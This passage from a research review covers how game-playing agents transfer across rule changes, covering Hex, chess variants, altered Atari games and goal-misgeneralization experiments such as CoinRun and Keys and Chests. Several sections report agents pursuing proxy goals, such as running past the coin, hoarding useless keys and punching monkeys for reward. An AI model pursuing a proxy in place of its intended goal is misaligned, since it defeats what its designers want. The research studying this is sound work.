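| 9×9 | 19 and 42 | 100 and 99 | 71 and 67 |
| 11×11 | 6 and 42 | 97 and 87 | 41 and 12 |
| 13×13 | 5 and 8 | 0 and 0 | 20 and 57 |
| 19×19 | 29 and 28 | 0 and 0 | 45 and 11 |

Some results differ so much between the two sets that a single percentage is not very informative. Others are stable. For example, on the 13×13 Hex board, models trained on the three smaller Diagonal Hex boards won at least 87% of their games in both sets, while models trained on the two larger ones lost every game.

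Soemers and colleagues suggest that the two games' rules for connecting may differ too much, or that ties may be responsible. Ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex. A value output trained on many ties would learn to predict results near 0, while every game of Hex ends in 1 or −1.

The Misère results show that lasting negative transfer can occur without a mismatch in ties. Neither Hex nor Misère Hex allows ties, yet the 19×19 Hex model won at most 3.3% of its Misère games after fine-tuning. A model can also recover from a badly mismatched value output. The 11×11 Hex model's value output initially had wins and losses reversed, but the model won 98.3% of its games after fine-tuning. Ties could still contribute to the failed transfers from Diagonal Hex, particularly if they are more frequent on its larger boards, but Soemers and colleagues don't report how often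 they occurred.

Poor early training is another possible cause. The models from the largest boards had trained the least, and in self-play a model learns from games that it generates itself. If it starts out playing badly, it may keep generating games that are unhelpful for training. Soemers and colleagues reset the final layers partly to make early play more random, but this made little difference overall. They didn't report the same test for Diagonal Hex to Hex. Poor early training also doesn't always do lasting harm. The 19×19 Hex model that failed at Misère Hex won 82% of its games after fine-tuning on 13×13 Hex.

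### Later work on matching games and combining networks

A peer-reviewed version of the Ludii study followed in 2023. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2024) summarize it in *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks*. They report testing 150 pairs of game variants in both directions, and they still found negative transfer alongside many successes. The method uses one set of matching rules for all of Ludii, which by then had more than 1,000 games, instead of separate instructions for each pair.

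Other researchers tried to find which parts of two games correspond. Piette, Stephenson and colleagues argue in *General Board Game Concepts* (2021) that the formal language used in the early studies makes this hard, because its descriptions contain no shared concepts such as a board or a capture. They added 428 such concepts to Ludii. In *Distance-Based Mapping for General Game Playing*, Jung and Hoey kept the older language but removed the need for a fixed list of variants. Their program estimates how many changes would turn part of one game's rule graph into part of the other's, then pairs the parts that need the fewest changes.

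In *Knowledge Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Agents in General Game Playing*, McEwan and Thielscher began training on a new game with a network already trained on another. They used a version of AlphaZero that accepts any game described in the formal language, and counted the rounds of training needed to reach a set number of wins against a standard tree-search program. For a version of Breakthrough with an inverted goal, starting from a network trained on the ordinary game reduced this from 1,500 rounds to 150. For inverted Connect-4 and Nim, transfer worked better when they reset the layer that outputs move probabilities.

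Changes in board size caused more trouble here than in the Ludii experiments. The number of inputs to this network depends on the game's rules, so even a slightly different Breakthrough board required new input layers and led to several hundred rounds of negative transfer. The network's design therefore partly determines which rule changes are easy to handle.

McEwan and Thielscher also trained one network to imitate several expert networks, each trained on a different game, and used it as the starting point for transfer. This network did better than every other transfer method on 14 of 16 variants. It still did poorly on inverted goals if none of the experts had learned one. When the Nim experts included one trained on an inverted version, the network showed no clear negative transfer on other inverted versions of Nim.

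## A chess network faced with new starting positions and a new objective

The transferred Hex and Shogi networks played with a tree search that used the new game's rules and could correct some of the networks' errors. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested a chess network that had neither search nor a list of legal moves. They trained it on ordinary chess, then had it play unfamiliar positions and two chess variants with no further training.

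The network is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 270 million parameters. It reads a description of the current position, assigns a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves and plays the most probable one. It learned by behavioural cloning, or imitation, from more than 525 million positions, each paired with the move the chess engine Stockfish preferred. The network has no separate value function, so anything it has learned about good positions shows only in the moves it chooses. Before training, the experimenters removed positions with unusual sets of pieces, which arise in ordinary chess when pawns promote, so that they could test the network on such positions.

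Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár took their data and design from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). The largest network in that paper learned to estimate the value of every legal move and reached grandmaster level against people on Lichess. Imitation provides less information, because it shows the best move but not how bad the others are. When Ruoss and colleagues compared the two methods in smaller networks, the imitator solved 65.7% of puzzles and the value predictor solved 83.3%. This may partly explain why the network that Mészáros and colleagues trained by imitation plays only about as well as an average Lichess player.

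### Legal moves and good moves

The study tests whether the network's move in each unfamiliar position is legal (rule extrapolation) and whether it is good (strategy adaptation). The first term comes from *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024), which studied artificial languages defined by a few rules. Suppose every string in a language is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. A prompt that begins with b has already broken the rule about order, but a model that still makes the two counts equal has extrapolated the remaining rule.

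All of the chess network's moves were legal on familiar positions. At least 96% were legal on most of the unfamiliar sets, including those with extra pieces and those where a player's bishops stand on squares of the same colour. The figure was 90.2% on the most extreme set, which was built around knights and rooks. In the unfamiliar puzzles, the network's only illegal moves involved pinned pieces, which can't move because that would expose their own king to attack. It made an illegal move in four of the 342 puzzles that contained a pinned piece.

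The network chose moves less reliably. In the unfamiliar puzzles, it matched Stockfish's first choice 67.7% of the time and completely solved 54.7% of them, compared with 58.8% of familiar puzzles. But a puzzle usually has only one good move, so any competent player will agree with Stockfish. On the knights-and-rooks boards, the network matched Stockfish only 2% of the time, which is what random play would achieve on a board with 50 legal moves.

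The legality tests used new positions, but every piece moved by the same rules as before. The results are good evidence that the network learned how a bishop moves, rather than just memorizing the bishop moves common in real games. They don't show what it would do if bishops moved differently, though it would presumably keep moving them the old way, because nothing in its input describes the rules.

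Whether a network plays legally also depends on how it was trained. Ruoss and colleagues found that a network trained by imitation chose a legal move at least 99.5% of the time, while one trained to predict values did so at most 10.5% of the time, because its training never included illegal moves. Chess engines usually avoid this problem by using a separate program to list the legal moves. *Position* (2024) reports a similar result for artificial languages. When prompts broke one rule, a transformer with ordinary training still followed the remaining rule in 43.7% of its completions. Two others, trained with an extra signal, predicted ordinary strings equally well but scored very differently on these prompts, so good performance on familiar data doesn't determine what a network will do on unfamiliar data.

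General-purpose language models have had more trouble making legal moves. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, placed pieces at random on 500 boards. At their lowest reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash gave illegal moves on 51.6% of these boards and Claude Opus 4.6 on 72.0%, compared with 0.2% and 2.2% in well-known openings. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, made no illegal moves, but it relies on a list of legal ones. With two seconds of search, its average move lost 0.54 pawns of value on the random boards and 0.04 in the openings. Pleiss and colleagues caution that the random boards may simply be harder to play well.

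Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on ordinary chess and tested it on checkmate puzzles made from three of the unusual sets, including the knights-and-rooks boards. In ordinary positions, the model picked the best of five moves 62% of the time, slightly ahead of the much larger general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b at 57%. On the unusual boards, it found a checkmate in 14.8% of puzzles, while gpt-oss-120b found one in 78.3%. Finding a checkmate is a different task from choosing among five moves, so the unusual boards may not explain the whole gap, but strength in ordinary chess was still a poor guide to performance on them.

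### Chess960

Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 arrangements. The pieces move as usual and checkmate still wins, but the network's training covered few of the positions that follow from a shuffled start. The table compares the network's results in ordinary chess, Chess960 and Horde, the study's second variant. Its tournament opponent was an engine at five weakened settings.

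| | Ordinary chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in tournament | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Tournament place out of six | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Tournament score | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Lichess players rated lower | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |
| Average rating of Lichess opponents | 1572 | 2041 | 1650 |
| Lichess games against people | 14% | 57% | 76% |

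The network's Lichess ratings suggest that shuffling the starting pieces did not weaken its play, but its ratings in ordinary chess and Chess960 are hard to compare. Lichess rates each variant separately, and the network faced different kinds of opponents in each. The network also doesn't receive earlier moves as input, so it often allows a draw by repetition. It drew 41% of its ordinary games on Lichess and only 14% of its Chess960 games, which may have lowered its ordinary rating.

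The tournament is a fairer comparison because the network faced the same five Stockfish settings in both games. It was rated 115 points above the middle setting in ordinary chess and 124 points below it in Chess960. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár suggest that Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position, whereas people rely on memorized openings and so also play worse when the pieces are shuffled.

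An earlier test fits this explanation. Ruoss and colleagues had a 9-million-parameter network play other programs on Lichess, and its rating fell from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539 in Chess960. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* attributes a fall of this kind to Ruoss and colleagues' grandmaster-level network, but the Chess960 rating they published is for this much smaller one.

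The network kept its old habits in its first moves. Across 959 shuffled starting positions, it advanced the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares 695 times. Stockfish did so 267 times and varied its choices much more. The network matched Stockfish's first choice in about 23% of starting positions, and its move was among Stockfish's top ten in 84% to 88%. However, a random choice could reach the top ten nearly as often. A starting position has at most 20 legal moves, or 12 without single-step pawn moves, which both players rarely choose. If Stockfish's top ten came from those 12, a random choice among them would be in the top ten 83% of the time.

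### Horde

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, while Black has the usual pieces. White still wins by checkmate, but Black has to capture every white piece. The network's input includes the pieces, whose turn it is, castling rights and a few other details of the position, but not the objective. When the network plays Black, the input shows that the white king is missing, but no position in its training linked a missing king to a different way of winning.

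The network came last in the Horde tournament, behind even the weakest setting of Fairy-Stockfish, the variant engine that replaced Stockfish here. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár report that it won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. They conclude that the network plays better with the usual pieces and a new goal than with 36 pawns and the usual goal.

The second number, 76, appears to be a mistake. According to the study's table of results, the engines won 205 of the 250 games in which the network played Black, and the tournament had no draws, so the network won 45 games as Black. Its total for both colours is 76, which matches its overall score of 15%.

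Even the corrected difference, between 45 wins as Black and 31 as White, may have little to do with the network. When the engines played each other, Black won 613 of 1,000 games, or 61%. Of the network's wins, 59% came as Black, about what one would expect if Black has the easier side. Twenty-one of its 45 wins as Black came against the weakest engine setting, and only two came against the strongest.

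### Compositional understanding or overlapping goals

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár interpret their results as evidence of compositional understanding, meaning that the network learned the parts of chess separately and can recombine them in new situations. The network's legal moves support this, since it can't have memorized replies to 36 pawns. So does the order in which it learned, because early in training it began to move only its own pieces and later it learned which of their moves were legal, first on familiar boards and then on unfamiliar ones. On strategy, they note that the network captures pieces when it plays Black in Horde, as Black needs to. A later version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, is more cautious, describing the network's strategic reasoning as "more limited" than its grasp of the rules.

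*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment* argues that this kind of network relies on memorized patterns rather than compositional understanding. It examines the grandmaster-level network with probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect human concepts, such as a well-placed knight, from the network's internal activity. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on 240 expert-labelled Chess960 positions. The paper describes the drop as 10–20%, but its table shows drops of only 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. The drop could also occur because the network represents the same concept differently in unfamiliar positions, so it is weak evidence for the paper's claim.

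The Horde wins have a simpler explanation. Capturing an undefended piece is usually good in ordinary chess, so a network that imitates Stockfish learns to do it often. In Horde, these captures also bring Black closer to its new objective, so a network that had not adapted to that objective at all would still capture pawns and win some games. In Misère Hex, by contrast, the old habit of connecting led directly to defeat.

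Entering a simple program that captures whenever it safely can could separate the two explanations. If the program won as often as the network, the network's wins would be evidence of nothing more than a habit of capturing. Testing the network on Antichess could also separate them, because players there try to lose their pieces and the habit would usually hurt.

Co and Konuganti ran a test of this kind on language models in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*. They chose 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder in Atomic chess, where captures cause explosions. Although the models had been told the new rule, they lost between 2.1 and 4.6 times as much winning probability under Atomic rules as under ordinary rules on the same positions. The problem did not show up without this selection of positions. A failure to adapt could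 go unnoticed in whole games of Horde for the same reason, since many of Black's old habits still produce useful moves.

Whether learned preferences help depends on the variant. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan had agents with different strategic preferences play each other in seven chess variants. Of the 11 strategic features they measured, six helped in some variants and hurt in others. Starting from preferences learned in another variant helped when the two variants were similar, but reliably hurt when the earlier variant had an inverted objective.

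## Atari agents tested on easier versions of their games

A network may play Horde badly because it failed to adapt to the new rules or because Horde is a harder game for it. New rules often make a task harder as well as different, so researchers working with Atari video games have tried to rule out added difficulty as a cause of lower scores by making the games easier.

### From harder modes to easier games

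Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, ran an early test using game modes that the designers had built in for human players. They used DQN, an algorithm that learns from screen images how much reward to expect from each action. They trained agents on the default modes of four games and tested them on other modes with no further training. In one game, Freeway, a chicken scores a point each time it crosses a busy road. In a mode where some cars speed up and slow down, these agents scored 15.8, while agents trained from scratch on that mode scored 29.9.

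The new mode was therefore playable, but the first agents' low score on it doesn't show that they had learned anything wrong. They may never have needed to judge a car whose speed changes. Much of their training was also reusable. Farebrother and colleagues trained agents on the default mode for 50 million frames, using methods that discourage memorization, and then on the new mode for 50 million more. These agents scored 32.2, while agents that spent all 100 million frames on the new mode scored 32.8.

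Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, argue for testing agents on simplified versions of their games. An agent that has learned to get a chicken past moving cars should do at least as well once the cars stop. If its score collapses, added difficulty is not a good explanation, and the agent probably relied on something in training that the change removed. Blüml and colleagues count a change as a simplification if people's scores hold steady or improve, so they also tested people.

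### Editing a game while it runs

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) changes Atari games by overwriting their memory while they run, because their source code isn't public. In Freeway, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Other cells control how the cars move, and writing the same number into each makes all the cars travel at the same speed.

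Finding the right cell can take some work. In Pong, a table-tennis game, two cells hold the position of the enemy's paddle. The game overwrites one of them at every step, so only changes to the other have any effect.

HackAtari, the resulting set of altered games, started with 50 variations of 16 games and had grown to more than 224 variations of over 33 games by the 2025 study. Some variations change only colours, while others remove enemies, keep objects from moving or rearrange a maze. Most were meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged.

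### An enemy that stops following the ball

In ordinary Pong, the enemy's paddle follows the ball up and down with a slight delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation above 99% between the vertical positions of the paddle and the ball. An agent can therefore tell how high the ball is from the enemy's paddle, which may even be the more reliable guide because the ball flickers on the screen.

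They discovered this shortcut in agents whose decisions people can read. These agents receive a list of objects and their positions, calculate relations such as distances, and choose an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. One tree based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. Maps of the parts of the screen that were important to ordinary neural networks had highlighted both paddles and the ball, so the problem was not visible in them.

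In HackAtari's "lazy enemy" version, the enemy's paddle stays still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back, so the paddle no longer follows the ball during that time. Suppose the enemy hits the ball near the top of the screen and it travels diagonally towards the bottom. In the ordinary game, the enemy's paddle would follow the ball down, and an agent that copied the paddle's height would end up in the right place. In the altered game, the enemy's paddle stays near the top, so the agent would wait there while the ball passed below. The agent would still return a ball that travelled straight across.

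A Pong score is the agent's points minus the enemy's, and the first side to reach 21 wins. In tests by Blüml and colleagues, agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, scored 18 in the original game and −15 in the altered one. The altered game is not harder to learn, since PPO agents that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues trained on it from the start scored 18.1.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found the best evidence that the enemy's paddle caused the failure by leaving the enemy out of the object list during training. Agents trained this way learned to play both ordinary Pong and a version with an invisible enemy. Agents trained with the enemy in view fell to the level of random play when it became invisible.

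Some agents depended on the shortcut less. With the lazy enemy, the score of IMPALA, an algorithm that collects experience from many copies of a game at once, fell only from 9 to 6. The score of agents that saw the objects but not the background fell from 18 to 12. The ordinary game makes the shortcut available, but an agent's design and training also affect whether the agent comes to depend on it.

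### Stopped cars and missing monkeys

In another variation, the cars in Freeway stand still and the chicken can cross safely. DQN agents' scores fell from 27 in the ordinary game to 0, and PPO agents' scores fell from 31 to 7.6, while IMPALA agents' scores rose from 33 to 35. The DQN and PPO agents may have done worse because they had learned to wait for cars to move on.

IMPALA's success did not carry over to a related variation labelled "stop all cars edge", in which the cars are presumably halted at the side of the screen. IMPALA scored only 11 there, while PPO scored 39. This reversed the two agents' ranking, even though both variations are very easy and the difference between them should have been minor.

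In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs through several floors to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. HackAtari removes the monkeys and coconuts. PPO agents' scores fell from 13,525 to 0, and no other algorithm that learns from screen images scored above 81. Human players' scores rose from 460 to 2,431.

The scoring in Kangaroo is partly responsible for what looks like the clearest case of a wrong goal, in which an agent stays on the bottom floor and punches monkeys instead of climbing to the joey. According to Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, an agent can earn more in total by punching than by climbing. It is therefore pursuing the reward it was trained on, even though the game's documentation describes a rescue. When the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their agents completed the level.

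The safe version of Kangaroo is also easier only for a player who already knows to climb. In tests by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, PPO agents trained on it from scratch for 10 million frames scored 0, as did random play. Untrained agents therefore probably almost never climbed far enough to earn a point, which left them with no reward to learn from. The score of 0 in Kangaroo may reflect a skill that the agents never learned, whereas PPO agents retrained on the altered version of Pong were able to master it.

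### Agents and people on the same changes

Blüml and colleagues compared six algorithms that learn from screen images: DQN, three methods related to it (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), PPO and IMPALA. The agents trained on ordinary games for 200 million frames and then played altered versions of 17 games without further training. The paper reports both 30 and 32 variations, and its full list contains 32.

To compare the agents with people, the researchers chose one variation of each of 15 games and recruited players online. Each person practised one ordinary game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. The study gives both 134 and 128 as the number of participants. According to its appendix, 160 people finished and 128 remained after exclusions, an average of between eight and nine per game.

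The table shows scores before and after the change for six of the games.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People | Random play after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 | −20.6 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 | 0.5 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 | 0 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 | 0 |
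| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 | 202 |

To compare games with different scoring scales, the researchers first subtracted the score of random play and then calculated the relative change:

Change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

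In Pong, PPO scored 38.6 points above random play before the change and 5.6 points above it afterwards, a loss of 85%. People went from 5.4 points above random play to 8.4, a gain of 55%. PPO's margin over random play after the change was still about the same as people's margin in the ordinary game. The experiment compares how well players cope with a change, so it shows that people coped much better than PPO, but not that they were better at Pong.

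People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars but made robberies more rewarding, and clearly worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. Under the study's definition, these two changes were not simplifications. Practice may explain some of the gains, because everyone played the altered version last and no comparison group kept playing the ordinary one. Practice is less likely to explain a fivefold rise in Kangaroo after only 15 more minutes.

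IMPALA did best among the agents that learn from screen images, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. Its average over all the variations stayed above human level even though it scored 0 in the altered versions of Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest, partly because it scored about 17 times as much as a human expert in the shooting game StarGunner. The expert scores also come from the ordinary games, and experts might do much better in the easier versions.

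The agents that combine object lists with decision trees lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Overall they lost about 20%, the smallest drop of any type of agent in the study.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong goals

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned misaligned policies, meaning that they chose the right actions in training for the wrong reasons. But a network can also fail because the screen looks unfamiliar. In Boxing, changing the player's colour to red reduced PPO's score from 99 to −1, even though the rules and the best strategy stayed the same. In the flying game River Raid, new colours alone reduced its score from 16,186 to 368, well below the 1,476 points scored by random play. These agents apparently could no longer recognize what was on the screen, which is a capability failure and not evidence about their goals.

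The effect of a colour change also depends on which objects change colour. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of blocks, PPO scored 391 in the ordinary game, 413 when all the blocks were red, and 4 when the paddle and ball were red instead.

Object-based agents help separate the two explanations because colour changes barely affect most of them. One type receives images that show only where the objects are. It scored 96 in Boxing both before and after the colour change, and in River Raid it slipped only from 7,958 to 7,850. Yet object-based agents also failed in ways that colour can't explain. When the two boxers swapped positions, the same type fell to −65, while PPO with the full image still scored 57. In Kangaroo without enemies, all the object-based agents scored 0.

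The objects in the input may still be unfamiliar, however. An agent trained with monkeys always present has never had to act without them, whether its input is pixels or a list of objects. The object-based results rule out one kind of unfamiliarity but not others, and they don't show that an agent is competently pursuing a different goal.

Even the Pong shortcut can be explained in two ways. The agent may be trying to return the ball but misjudging where it is, or it may have learned the proxy goal of keeping level with the enemy's paddle. It would move the same way in both cases, as would the agent that steps onto the broken bridge. The scores also don't show whether a particular network stays level with the motionless paddle or just moves erratically. Recordings of the two paddles' positions could show which.

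Kangaroo would be easier to test. Researchers could put a single monkey on an upper floor. An agent whose goal was to punch monkeys should climb towards it, if it knew how, while an agent that had only learned a routine for the bottom floor would stay there.

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games in code that researchers can edit directly. This lets them move the ladders in Kangaroo, for example, which HackAtari can't do because the ladders' positions are not in the game's memory. The team trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games and again found that most changes, including simplifications, lowered the agents' scores. They warn that some changes alter the objective or the best strategy, so a lower score does not always indicate poor generalization.

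These tests still used PPO, an algorithm from 2017. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes *AtariBench*, a benchmark that tests vision-language models (which process both images and text) on 20 Atari games. PPO agents ranked first in 14 of the 16 games that allowed a comparison, even though the games pause while the vision-language models choose their moves. The ranking doesn't measure how the models respond when a game becomes easier.

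## Agents that stay competent and pursue the wrong object

The Atari scores don't show whether an agent was pursuing a different goal or had stopped playing competently. Langosco and colleagues designed games in which the agent's route helps distinguish the two, and their results were the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They trained agents with PPO on randomly generated levels, then moved or replaced objects and tested the agents without further training.

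### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test agents on unseen levels. The agent starts at the far left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin gives a reward. Because the coin is always at the end, collecting it and running to the end require the same behaviour.

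Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then put the coin in random places the agents could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so its score needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*'s repeat of the experiment on 50,000 levels, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. *CoinRun* attributes the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

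Shah and colleagues ran a more direct check by making the coin invisible, and their agents earned almost the same reward as before. Langosco and colleagues also made the coin invisible, as a baseline, but their agents missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so seeing the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often in testing, and randomizing more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each training level was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere. Both remedies require the designer to know in advance that the coin might move, whereas regret-based training is designed to find informative levels automatically.

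*CoinRun* describes a method that needs no rewards from levels where the coin has moved. A proprietary algorithm compared images from 50 such levels with images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose the correct one by looking at two images. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since this agent, unlike the standard agent, trained on levels with moved coins.

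### Mazes with cheese, lines and gems

In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. Training with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner helped more as the region grew, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

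One possible reason is that heading for the corner was still a good way to start, wherever the cheese was in the region. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the remedy worked for Shah and colleagues even though their coins, spread over the last part of each level, also stayed near the end.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these maze agents, trained with the cheese somewhere in a 5×5 corner region. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner. Using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes split, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was nearer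 in a straight line, even after they allowed for the walking distance.

They also looked inside the network. About halfway through, its activity forms 128 grids, each a coarse map of the maze, and 11 of these track the position of the cheese. Raising a single value in one grid, out of 32,768 across all 128, often sent the agent to the matching place in the maze. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more reliably, so other parts of the network probably track it too. An agent can therefore represent the cheese's location even if it often goes somewhere else.

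In a third experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that it had learned to look for the colour rather than the shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in simpler mazes and found a more specific cause. The network receives separate red, green and blue images. Yellow appears in both the red and green images, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either one alone.

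Most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents also chose the yellow gem over a red line. When the alternative was a green line, many chose the line and others chose the gem, although the agents differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and training levels. They suggest that agents relying on the green image chose the green line, while those relying on the red image, where a green line doesn't show up, chose the gem. An apparent preference for colour or shape may therefore come from an arbitrary choice of image during training.

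Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one combined high capability with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line. A test of a few agents would probably have missed it.

### Collecting things that are no longer useful

Agents can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to the reward. In Keys and Chests, an agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them with twice as many keys as chests.

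With three keys and six chests, for example, every key is useful, but with six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless and collecting them only delays the reward. The agents still went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

Shah and colleagues found a similar effect just by making test episodes longer than training episodes. In their Monster Gridworld, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. A shield destroys the monster that hits it, so shields become useless once the monsters are gone. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step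 episodes had experienced the later period with fewer monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

In another experiment, the agent's own actions created the new situation. It earned a reward for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left, and it learned continuously, with no resets. Early on, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once the agent became good at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees in most copies of the environment, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

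### The actor and the critic learned different things

PPO trains a policy, called the actor, and a value function, called the critic. The critic's estimates help train the actor, but the actor doesn't use them to select actions. In the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, the actor and critic shared a network.

To test what the CoinRun critic valued, researchers compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

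Langosco and colleagues then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, so an agent that followed the critic should have stopped there or turned back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

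In training, the agent always received its reward next to that wall, which would explain the critic's estimate. Training never included anything beyond the wall, so nothing forced the actor and critic to agree there. An agent that used this critic to score positions in a tree search might well have stopped at the wall. How an agent uses its value function can therefore affect which goal it appears to have.

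*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined agents with separate actor and critic networks. The two networks specialized in different kinds of information, and the actor benefited from training that encouraged it to use information shared across levels. The critic also influenced what data the agent collected, so it can affect what the actor learns even without a shared network.

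### A language model that asks an unnecessary question

The same kind of failure can occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example had two unknown variables, and the computer asked for both values before answering.

The model handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it first output the question "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied. The instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known, but the examples fit equally well with always asking at least one question. The model's weights did not change during the task, so the ambiguity came entirely from the prompt.

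### Moved objects and changed rules

Of these tests, only the permeable wall changed the dynamics or the reward function. Moving the coin changes only the starting state, so unlike breaking the bridge, it doesn't change the true value of any position.

The ambiguity behind these failures also matters when rules change, because a new rule can make the proxy goal and the intended goal require different actions, just as moving an object can.

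The agents' competence may not carry over when the rules change. They kept avoiding monsters because jumping worked as it had in training. If gravity had changed, they might have fallen into every pit, and their behaviour would have revealed little about their goal. The remedy of placing coins randomly during training may not carry over either, because it doesn't prepare an agent for different gravity. And if collecting the coin began to reduce the score, an agent that had correctly learned to collect it would do worse than one that ran past it.

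### Training on one coloured shape and then another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what remains of an old goal when the reward function changes and training continues. They trained agents in 8×8 mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Agents gained 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 points for every other step, and each episode lasted at most 200 steps.

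Brown and Young trained one agent for 3 million steps on each of 12 possible goals, which were objects in three colours and four shapes. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one on each red or black object. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. Another 190 agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, for a total of 298.

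To test the agents, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They added one new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

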